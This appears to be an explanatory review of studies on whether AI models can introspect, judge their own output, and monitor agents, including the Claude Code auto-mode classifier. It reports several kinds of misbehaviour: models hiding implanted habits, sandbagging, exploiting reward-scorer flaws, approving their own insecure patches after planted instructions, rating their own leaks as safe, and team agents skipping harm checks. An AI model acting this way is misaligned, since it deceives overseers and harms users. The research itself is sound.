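Singh and colleagues looked for ways a model could pass experiments that seemed to show introspection without introspecting. In one of these experiments, Ji-An and colleagues showed a model sentences about everyday conduct, each with a label computed from the model's own activations, and had it predict the labels of new sentences. Ji-An and colleagues took success as a sign that the model could monitor those activations.

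Some of the labels came from the main patterns of variation in the activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict these labels from the numerical codes for the words, before the network processes them in context. These classifiers predicted the labels as well as the model did, or better. Other labels came from a probe for ethical violations, so the model could have succeeded just by judging the ethics of the sentences. To test this, they shuffled the violation labels before training the probe, so that it defined an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to ethics. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common label.

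Singh and colleagues also examined work by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicts between a model's stored knowledge and a claim in its prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly each answer figured in its own processing. A classifier that received only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and not the sentence that created the conflict, did as well or better. For the true answer in Gemma 3 27B, the classifier was right 57% of the time, compared with 48% for the model. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier picked up something as simple as how common the names are.

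Concept injection passes the privileged-access test because the text does not reveal the injection. But Lindsey compared injected trials only with normal ones, so a model that answered yes whenever its state was unusual would score as well as one that recognised an injection. To distinguish between these two kinds of model, Singh and colleagues added trials with a "gaslight" prompt, which tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and must keep bringing it up. These trials change the prompt but inject nothing into the activations.

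The table covers three of the five open-weight models tested. It gives the share of trials in which each model reported an injected thought when the only other option was to report that nothing had happened.

| | Nothing done | Activations altered | Prompt manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

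Gemma labelled manipulated prompts as injections far more often than it detected real injections, though its rates varied widely between concepts. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but they also labelled many manipulated prompts as injections. Only Qwen2.5 72B mostly avoided this mistake, because it almost never reported anything.

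The models did no better when "prompt manipulation" was one of the options. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B called real injections "injection" 40.2% of the time and "prompt manipulation" 37.6%. When the prompt had been manipulated, it answered that nothing had happened 55% of the time, although the manipulation was plainly visible.

Singh and colleagues argue that success in Lindsey's version doesn't establish introspection, because a general sensitivity to irregularity would produce the same answers. They do not conclude that these models cannot introspect, and they think training could probably teach a model to tell the two interventions apart. They could not test the Claude models because outsiders have no access to the activations.

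Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reject the contrast. They count noticing an internal anomaly as introspective if the report depends on the internal change and does not simply translate it into words. Much of this disagreement is about what "introspection" means. The results of Singh and colleagues are a problem for detecting misunderstandings under either definition, because a sensor that confuses an odd prompt with an altered state will also go off for reasons unrelated to the user.

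### Evidence of inside knowledge

In a harder test, Zou and colleagues kept the text identical, injected a concept at one of ten positions or at none, and asked the model for the position. Three models from different families named the right position in 44%, 54% and 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. A general tendency to say yes cannot explain this accuracy. These reports would still be a noisy sensor, because the models also named a position in 11% to 37% of trials with no injection. The figures also come from the concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials.

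In all three models, Zou and colleagues found one group of components that influences whether the model reports a change and another that helps select the position. Resetting the first group suppressed the report even while the second still encoded the position, so a model can encode the right answer without reporting it.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured how large that gap can be. They disturbed a model's processing of one of nine numbered sentences, then compared how often the model and a linear probe trained on its activations identified the right sentence. When they disturbed the first layer of OLMo 3 32B, the probe was correct 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Six layers later, the probe's accuracy was 83.1% and the model's was 37.7%.

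This is a measurable example of the third fault from the engineer's case, a report that does not reflect the state behind it. However, a probe could also find the sentence in untrained networks with random weights up to 31.5% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Information about where a disturbance occurred spreads easily through a network. Rubin and colleagues therefore warn that locating a disturbance is weak evidence that a model can report the rest of its computation.

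*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers injected a "pain" state into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour and remained readable in the activations where the answer forms. However the researchers asked, the model reported the state no more often than in matched control trials, with one exception, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points. After training, the same model could name the state without error.

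Researchers have also tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict how it would respond in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first model predicted itself more accurately, which suggests that it had information the records lacked. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access, but point out that the model may just compute the answer it would give and then report the property it was asked about. That ability would be useful, but it would not help in the engineer's case, because a generator that simulated its own response would produce the same message with the same omission.

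Song and colleagues found no such advantage for linguistic knowledge. They asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. According to Lindsey, Song and colleagues say that models predict similar models well, and every model is most similar to itself. That would explain Binder and colleagues' result without any special self-inspection. Training may also explain part of the difference between the two studies, since Binder and colleagues trained their models for the task.

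The newest broad test, by Blandfort and Pawar, supports Song's conclusion. The models they tested predicted their own behaviour no better than that of AI agents in general. Strong 2026 models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own. A model's behaviour correlated more strongly with other models' answers about *themselves* (0.35) than with its own answers (0.24). The one reliable effect of asking a model about itself was that it gave rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than those it gave for a generic agent. A company that asks its assistant whether it has misled the engineer should expect a similar bias.

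Models can nevertheless learn to report accurately on themselves without being trained to do so. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices for 100 invented characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character weighted five attributes, such as noise and price, at random, so the model could not infer the weights from common sense. The training data showed only the choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the weights.

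Early in training, the model's choices already followed the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its stated weights had little to do with its choices (0.25). Later, the first correlation had risen only to 0.92, while the second had risen to 0.83. During training, information about preferences moved to earlier layers, where the parts of the network that produce reports could perhaps use it. Smaller models learned to choose just as well, but their reports never became accurate, and two of these models gave reports that ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

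A model can be very good at a task and unable to report how it does the task. Atkinson and colleagues propose a way to check such reports without relying on their content. They estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. In 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, the average similarity between the patterns was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. So far, the check has worked only in this narrow setting.

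### Training models to report on themselves

OpenAI has tried to train models directly to give honest reports of their own behavior. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early version of its method, in which a model reports when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers gave GPT-5 ordinary training tasks and, in a quarter of cases, had it report afterward whether it had complied with OpenAI's safety policy.

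The reward for a confession depends only on its honesty. Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line. Unlike an offender who calls a real tip line, the model keeps any reward its bad behaviour earned and receives another for confessing. They hypothesise that models trained this way will confess as honestly as they can.

To reward honesty, the training process has to judge whether a confession is true. It can do this when the model has ignored an instruction or skipped a test, because the lapse is usually visible in the model's work. The assistant could learn to confess that it never mentioned the option that turns on the backup, since anyone can compare its message with the script. It could not learn this way to report that the engineer had misunderstood, unless someone tested engineers and supplied the results.

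In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) implanted the behaviours themselves, so they knew what each model should report. They made hundreds of copies of one model and trained each to have a known habit, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single small set of extra weights, the *adapter*, on many of these copies so that each would describe its own habit when the adapter was attached. Finally, they attached the adapter to models they had not used to train it.

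One test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that their makers had trained them not to admit. An AI investigator with access to the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The investigator had ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as success. A model with 52 implanted habits admitted 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it. Even with the adapter, it never mentioned the goal that the habits served, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers.

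False alarms are a serious problem when models report their own behaviour. Two models that deliberately underperformed to hide their abilities claimed behaviour of this kind in 33.0% of responses, but comparable models that didn't underperform also claimed it in 15.8%. If 100 of 1,000 responses came from underperforming models, these rates would produce 33 correct claims and about 142 false ones, so only 19% of the claims would be right. That is nearly twice the base rate of 10%, and ten other detection methods had failed on the same two models, but a single claim would still be too unreliable to act on.

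The adapter also works best on habits the model acquired after the version used as the adapter's starting point. It reported two such habits in 22% and 26% of responses, but in only 8% and 10% when the starting version already had them. The starting version would probably already have a general tendency to overestimate how much users know. The adapter also describes habits, whereas the company needs to know about one engineer on one occasion.

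### Which self-reports are worth collecting

A self-report takes only one extra prompt, so it can be worth having even if it is weak evidence. The best self-reports to ask for are statements that someone can check without trusting the model, such as a list of the assumptions behind its message. Because these can be checked, it doesn't matter whether the model introspected or just reread the conversation to produce them.

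A model's admissions about its work are useful for the same reason. If it reports "I did not check what happens if the script stops halfway", a reviewer knows where to look and can confirm the omission from the record. The model's explanation of *why* it left something out deserves little weight, given the apples case and the invented reason for "bread". The software should not accept "she understood" as sufficient evidence that the user did, because a report that misses most failures barely lowers the odds of one.

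Before relying on any self-report, developers should give a different model the same conversation and ask it the same question. If its answers predict failures just as well, the generator's report contains no inside knowledge, and the other model may be the better choice because its errors may differ from the generator's.

These experiments all check a model's reports against facts about the model itself, such as a vector that researchers injected, a habit they implanted, the weights behind its choices or its conduct on a task. None of them tests a report about the user's understanding. A search found no study that compares a model's introspective report on its user's understanding with a test of that user.

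Concept injection would make such a study possible. Engineers would read the assistant's message and then take a test without AI help. The researchers would then ask the generator whether each engineer had understood, once normally and once while injecting a vector for "expert" or "novice" into its model of that engineer. The test result is already fixed, so if the answer changes, the altered user model must have caused it. The size of the change in the answer would show how far a wrong user model can distort the report, and comparing the normal answers with the test results would give the report's miss rate.

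## Judging the output in the same conversation, in a fresh one, or with another model

Besides asking the assistant about its own state, the company's software can have a model review the assistant's message and judge whether the engineer understood it. The reviewer could be the assistant in the same conversation, a fresh copy of it, or a different model.

These arrangements differ in how much the judge shares with the generator. A model's *context* is the text it is processing. Its *weights* are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it processes text. Two models with different weights may still have learned from much of the same data, and any judge may receive the same evidence about the user as the generator.

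| Judge | Separated from the generator | Still shared |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | Nothing | Context, weights, training data, evidence |
| Same model, new conversation | Context | Weights, training data, evidence |
| Another model | Context, weights, some training data | Much public text, evidence |
| Another model with different evidence | All of these, at least in part | Much public text |

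### The same conversation

A follow-up question in the same conversation takes little extra computation, because the computer can reuse the work it has already done on the text. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects the quality of the judgement. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated code and computer actions in three formats. In the same-turn format, a model wrote a patch (a small change to a program) and rated it in the same reply. In the previous-turn format, the patch was in the model's last message and the user then asked for a rating. In the baseline, the patch was in a user's message in a new conversation. A model shows *self-attribution bias* if it rates the same action as safer or more correct in its own turn than in the baseline.

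The researchers used real problems from open-source software and ran each project's tests to see which patches worked. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, its ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. At 0.89, the model rates the failing patch higher in about 11 of every 100 pairs of a working and a failing patch, compared with 1 in 100 in a new conversation. Most of the change came from the failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of the working ones, so a sensor with this bias is more likely to miss failures.

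The bias also affected judgements of safety. Khullar and colleagues planted fake maintainers' comments in source files to steer models into writing insecure code, and kept only the patches in which the model had followed them. In one setting, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve such a patch. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 at baseline, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

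Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before rating did not consistently help. Stating who wrote the patch also made little difference. In a new conversation, a model's average rating usually changed by less than half a point out of ten whether the prompt named that model, another model or nobody as the author. The bias seems to come from the patch's position in the conversation, so the company should move the message to a new conversation and need not worry much about hiding who wrote it.

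Every model in the study showed the bias in some settings but not all. The tasks were short and simple, so the size of the effect in a long working session is unknown.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

The bias is usually strongest when a model rates something it has just produced. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, presented in the conversation as its own, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both formats. If the wording of the prompts had caused the bias, it should have appeared here too. Khullar and colleagues infer that models somehow recognise their own work.

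Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples from people or other models, because they only have to label them once. Such a test would have given the self-check a score of 0.99, but it scores 0.89 on the model's own patches. An *on-policy test*, which uses outputs the monitoring model has just produced, would have revealed the difference.

The alarm level can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose the company tests its assistant's self-check on another model's messages. Misleading messages score about 3 out of 10 and sound ones about 8, so the company flags anything below 6. If the assistant gives its own misleading messages a 6 or 7, the sensor will miss nearly all of them, and the company could not have predicted this from the test results.

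Tests on fixed examples can sometimes reveal the bias. In one set of computer-use scenarios, ratings shifted noticeably when the action appeared in the model's turn, even though the rating models had not produced the scenarios. But a developer who sees no shift on examples the model didn't produce has learned little about whether the self-check is biased in use.

### The blind spot and self-preference

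Researchers have described two other ways in which models judge their own work leniently. Both are easy to confuse with self-attribution bias, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

The *self-correction blind spot* is a model's failure to correct an error in its own turn that it would correct in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* measures it as 1 minus the ratio of the two success rates. If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own turn, the blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%.

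These models were able to correct the errors, since adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The blind spot probably arises because developers train assistants largely on polished answers, which rarely show anyone noticing and correcting a mistake. Models trained on long reasoning, which contains many such corrections, had a small blind spot or none.

In these tests, the model continues from the error without being asked for a verdict, whereas Khullar's models were asked for a rating and gave one that was too generous. This difference may explain why reasoning helps with the blind spot but not with self-attribution bias. Another difference is that the blind spot appears with planted errors, while the rating bias in the patch experiment largely disappeared when someone else had written the code.

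*Self-preference* concerns a choice between two different texts. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), three models compared news summaries. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and other models with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 preferred their own summaries more strongly after being trained to recognise them better. This suggested that models favour their own work because they recognise it, but a model may also prefer its own text because that text is better.

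*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers to separate justified self-preference from bias. Strong models mostly preferred their own answers when those answers were right. But Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time on mathematics problems where that answer was wrong and the other was right. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency.

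Most of this apparent favouritism arises because judges fail to identify the right answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong answer from another model. A judge that was favouring itself should then have stopped choosing the wrong answer, but mostly it did not. This comparison accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in four earlier studies, and only about half of the individual results remained statistically significant. Some bias was real, however. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, kept about half of its measured preference on one dataset.

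This matters for the engineer because a judge that overlooks the backup option will approve the message no matter who wrote it, so hiding the author's identity from the judge cannot fix the problem.

### What a new conversation leaves in place

In a new conversation, the judge has no earlier message to stay consistent with, but it has the same weights as the generator, so if the generator was wrong about the engineer, the judge probably will be too.

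*Self-Correction Bench* takes its headline figure from planted errors, but it also tested errors that models had really made in mathematics and factual answers. Even when these errors were presented as a user's text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or failed to use what they knew.

Khullar's baseline AUROC of 0.99 looks much better, but the model in that test had a scoring guide and an explicit request to rate a patch. The two results suggest that a fresh copy can judge its own work well on some tasks when asked directly, but that a developer should not assume this for other tasks. Judging the engineer's understanding is probably harder than judging a patch, because the answer depends heavily on information that is not in the text.

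### How often different models make the same mistakes

When models are wrong, they are often wrong in the same way, even though models from different companies have different weights and at least some different training data. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 had the right answer.

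Different models also make correlated errors in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the questions, whereas a statistical model that already allowed for correlated errors predicted 2.3%.

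Models can also be confident in the mistakes they share. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both missed 15 of 46 difficult science questions and gave the same wrong answer to 10 of them, about twice as many as chance would predict. The sample is small, but both providers' models gave these shared wrong answers with high confidence.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what a panel of judges is worth when its errors overlap. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as

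k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a measured correlation of 0.391, that is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth only 2.5. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. Some of these items are ambiguous even to people, so not every "error" is a plain mistake, but shared difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

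Choosing a judge from a different family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims and counted how many false claims both accepted. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

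The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, the average for pairs from the same family, both would accept about 9.8%. With a correlation of 0.26, the average for pairs from different families, both would still accept about 8.2%.

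The real differences were even smaller. Gorbett and colleagues read each model's verdict with a probe and found that pairs from the same family shared 9.8% of false claims, while pairs from different families shared 8.9%. With another kind of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the accuracy of the two models and the particular pairing matter more than who made the models.

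Developers can expose some shared errors without knowing the truth by asking about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations. A judge that accepts both "she knows the backup needs an option" and "she does not know the backup needs an option" must be wrong about one of them. If two judges do this, they share an error. In the study, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text answers were false, and this check could prove without labels that at least 11% were false. But the check misses cases where a judge accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent.

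None of these studies asked models to judge a user's understanding, but they do show that a second model is worth trying and that nobody should treat its agreement as confirmation. As with Knight and Leveson's programs, the company has to measure how often the two judges make the same mistakes, especially if it plans to combine them.

### More agents can mean less checking

A company could also give the work to a team of agents, hoping one will notice what another missed. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that teams may check less than a single agent does. They had Claude models build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases for an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents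 had to choose between them. In some runs a single agent did everything, and in others a manager divided the work among eight coders, all running on the same model.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How safely a model behaves when working alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how its teams will behave on another task.

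Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their assigned parts. They were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm when they did discover it. When the analysis accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 points to 4. The link was weaker for the recommender. The Claude model that labelled the behaviours knew how each run had ended, although it had to quote evidence from the record for every label.

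The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, able to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system, and neither did a group chat.

In the engineer's case, one agent might check that every sentence in the explanation is true and another that the script runs, but neither may consider what she will conclude about the backup. One judge should be responsible for deciding whether she is ready to approve the change, and able to withhold approval.

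### A separate judge in use

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally required users to approve its commands. In "auto mode", a separate classifier decides which risky actions can go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier as a Claude Sonnet 4.6 model that receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. The software removes all the agent's prose so that it cannot bias the classifier's decision, and removes the results of earlier commands because they could contain hostile instructions.

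In this arrangement, the judge has a different context and different evidence from the agent. Their training differs much less, because both are Claude models.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with different evidence. When it also received the agent's prose and the results of commands, it did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. More evidence can therefore make a judge worse, but a judge needs the user's own words to determine what the user wants.

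The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.

| | False alarms (10,000 ordinary actions) | Misses (52 real cases of overstepping) | Misses (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

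The second stage removes nearly all false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user meant. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Separating the classifier from the agent protected it from the agent's arguments, but did not help it work out what the user meant. A judge of the engineer's understanding would face the same difficulty.

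Later results vary widely with the test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The classifier blocked 89% of these commands, while 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6%. The testers' catch rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Improvements cut the classifier's miss rate on attacks designed to defeat it from 12% to 7%. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test with deliberately vague instructions, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far (115 of 142). This is a second-hand account of a test built to be hard. Still, a company that reads a low miss rate in a developer's report should ask how clear the users' instructions were.

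### Ratings of clarity

The simplest question to ask a fresh judge is whether the message is clear. Models' answers agree moderately well with people's judgements. In *Readability Reconsidered* (2025), models' ratings had correlations of about 0.4 to 0.7 with human judgements across five datasets and were consistently among the best measures tested. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports correlations of about 0.5 for two models.

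But an opinion that a text is readable is poor evidence that someone understood it, as the students who used a chatbot in Aslanov's experiment showed. The comparisons found in a search all use people's ratings rather than tests of comprehension, so it is unknown how well a model's rating of clarity predicts comprehension.

Some evidence suggests that such ratings are too generous. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people and three model judges assessed explanations of software failures. The two groups largely agreed on whether an explanation gave the cause and a way to act on it, but the models rated about 90% of the explanations brief enough, compared with 58% for the people.

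Models acting as judges may also reward polished prose. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) had six models rate the abstracts of a leading AI conference from 1987 to 2024. The ratings rose after 2022, when AI writing assistants became common, although standard formulas showed a long decline in readability. The formulas are crude, so the models' ratings could be right. But if fluent prose alone raises a judge's rating, the judge will miss the explanations most likely to give readers an illusion of understanding.

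### A better question about the engineer

A judge does much better when asked what will happen if the reader acts on the explanation. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), models explained why a request had been refused, and an exact check determined whether changing the facts each explanation named would get the request approved. When three judges rated whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, but these ratings barely distinguished advice that worked from advice that did not (AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.62). When the judges rated whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67.

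Like much of that advice, the engineer's explanation is true, but acting on it leads to mistakes. The judge should therefore predict what she would do. It also helps if the judge is less knowledgeable. *JRE-L* (2025), which describes a system for writing popular science articles, reports poor results from asking a model to rate readability. The system instead has a smaller model read each article and take notes, and uses the quality of the notes to guide revisions.

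For the backup case, the company could split the judgement in two. The first judge receives the engineer's messages and the assistant's reply, but not the script, because a judge that had read the script might fill in the missing option for her. Its prompt could be:

> An engineer wrote the messages below and then received the reply that follows them. Suppose a colleague runs the script with no options and it damages the table. How would the engineer expect to get the data back? Use only these texts, and quote the words that support your answer. Point out anything she wrote that suggests she knows more than the reply tells her. Then give the chance, from 0 to 100, that her answer would differ from yours.

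The second judge receives the script and the predicted answer, and decides whether recovering the data that way would work. If the first judge predicts that she would restore the automatic backup, the second should find that no such backup exists, and the software can raise an alarm before she approves the change.

Both judges should work in new conversations, with the assistant's reply placed in a user message. The software should leave out the generator's reasoning and any notes it made about the user's expertise, since these could pass on its mistake. It has to keep the assistant's prose, which Claude Code removes, because that is what the user read.

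Even a perfect judge would lack some of the facts, such as whether the user opened the script herself, used the option last month, or approved the change without reading the reply.

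## Measuring understanding from what the user does

All the judges described so far work from text. *Behavioural measurement* infers a user's understanding from what the user does, so it adds evidence that the generator never had.

In the earlier example, 1,000 engineers had identical transcripts and 100 of them misunderstood, so a sensor that read only the transcripts could do no better than guess. Suppose the software also asks each engineer one question about the backup. Of the 100 who misunderstood, 80 answer wrongly, and so do 90 of the 900 who understood. If a wrong answer counts as an alarm, the AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.85.

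Many companies already record when users approve an AI's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who work with AI coding agents, and 63% of 203 respondents required approval or a warning before risky actions. But 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agents' output. An engineer might click "approve" because she understood the change, because she misunderstood it, or because she had forty more to review.

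### Asking "is that clear?"

The easiest check is to ask the engineer whether the message was clear. If she says no, she has noticed that she is confused, but a "yes" is only weak evidence that she understood, because people with a false belief also say yes.

Psychologists have a standard experiment for measuring how well people judge their own comprehension. Participants read several texts, rate how well they understood each one, and then take a test on each. For every participant, the researchers compare the order of the ratings with the order of the scores, usually with the Goodman–Kruskal gamma:

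γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of texts in which the text with the higher rating also has the higher score, and D is the number in which it has the lower score. Pairs with a tie don't count. A gamma of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the ratings don't predict the scores.

According to *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval*, average gammas cluster near 0.25 to 0.27 across studies. At that level, a reader's ratings order about 63 of every 100 untied pairs correctly, compared with 50 by chance.

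People can judge their understanding of a text more accurately if they first try to recall it after a delay. In work by Thiede and colleagues, described in *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension*, adults' gammas rose from 0.27 to about 0.70 when they waited a while after reading each text, then wrote down a few keywords for it before rating their understanding. At 0.70, the ratings put about 85 of every 100 pairs of texts in the right order. Straight after reading, people still remember the wording and can mistake this for understanding. Later they mostly remember the gist, so trying to recall the text tests what they understood.

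This would help the engineer less than the figures suggest, because she approves the change within minutes, while the wording is fresh. And her keywords might be "old column, backup, can undo", which would come to mind easily and make her more confident.

These studies compare one person's ratings of several texts, whereas a company needs to compare many people's ratings of one message. The tasks differ too much for the figure of 63 to carry over directly. Ratings did track test scores among the students Balepur and colleagues studied, so they are worth storing, provided they are not treated as the outcome.

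It is also easy to raise people's ratings without knowing whether they understand more. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised people's perceived understanding of charts about AI decisions by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their perceived trust by 0.26. The readers may have understood more, or the fluent text may just have made the charts feel less intimidating, and the ratings can't distinguish between the two.

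### Four tests for the engineer

Direct tests ask the user to do something that requires the understanding being tested. The table lists four, roughly in order of the effort they take, each written for the backup case.

| Test | What the software asks | What suggests the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted question | "A colleague types the script's name and presses Enter. Tomorrow the team wants the old column back. Where is the copy?" | She picks "in the backup the script made" |
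| Explaining it back | "Write instructions for the colleague who will run this tonight, including how to undo it." | Her undo step relies on a backup, but nothing in her instructions creates one |
| Prediction | "Tonight's run stops halfway. What will the team be able to restore, and from where?" | She expects to restore the column from the script's backup |
| Acting on the advice | "Here is a test copy of the database. Run the script, then bring the column back." | She runs the script without the option and then searches for a backup |

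The **targeted question** takes seconds to answer and needs no judgement to mark, but it works only if someone with the likely misunderstanding would answer it wrongly. If the software asked whether the script contains a backup step, she would correctly say yes despite her misunderstanding. The choices should also include "nowhere, unless someone made one separately" and "I don't know". If an engineer picks "I don't know", she is aware of the gap in her knowledge, and the software can show her the relevant line. If she picks the automatic backup, the software needs to correct her.

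**Explaining it back** resembles *teach-back*, in which a doctor or nurse asks patients to explain their treatment in their own words. It doesn't require anyone to guess the misunderstanding in advance. If the engineer has also confused two tables, her instructions will probably show it, whereas the question about the copy would not. But omissions are ambiguous. An expert may leave out the option because every colleague knows about it, and a strict marker would raise a false alarm.

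Someone also has to mark the explanation, because giving one does not reliably make people see what they have missed. *Does increasing social presence enhance the effectiveness of writing explanations?* reports an experiment in which students either recalled what they had studied or explained it in writing, in a chat or aloud. All four groups then overestimated their understanding by 0.5 to 0.85 standard deviations, with no significant difference between them. If the software had the engineer write her instructions and then asked whether she was happy with them, it would still be relying on her own judgment of her understanding, as it does when it asks "is that clear?"

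**Prediction** tests whether the user can apply what she knows to a case the message did not cover. It can reveal that she understands less than she thinks. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people read explanations of an AI system's behaviour and felt they understood it, but did poorly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases.

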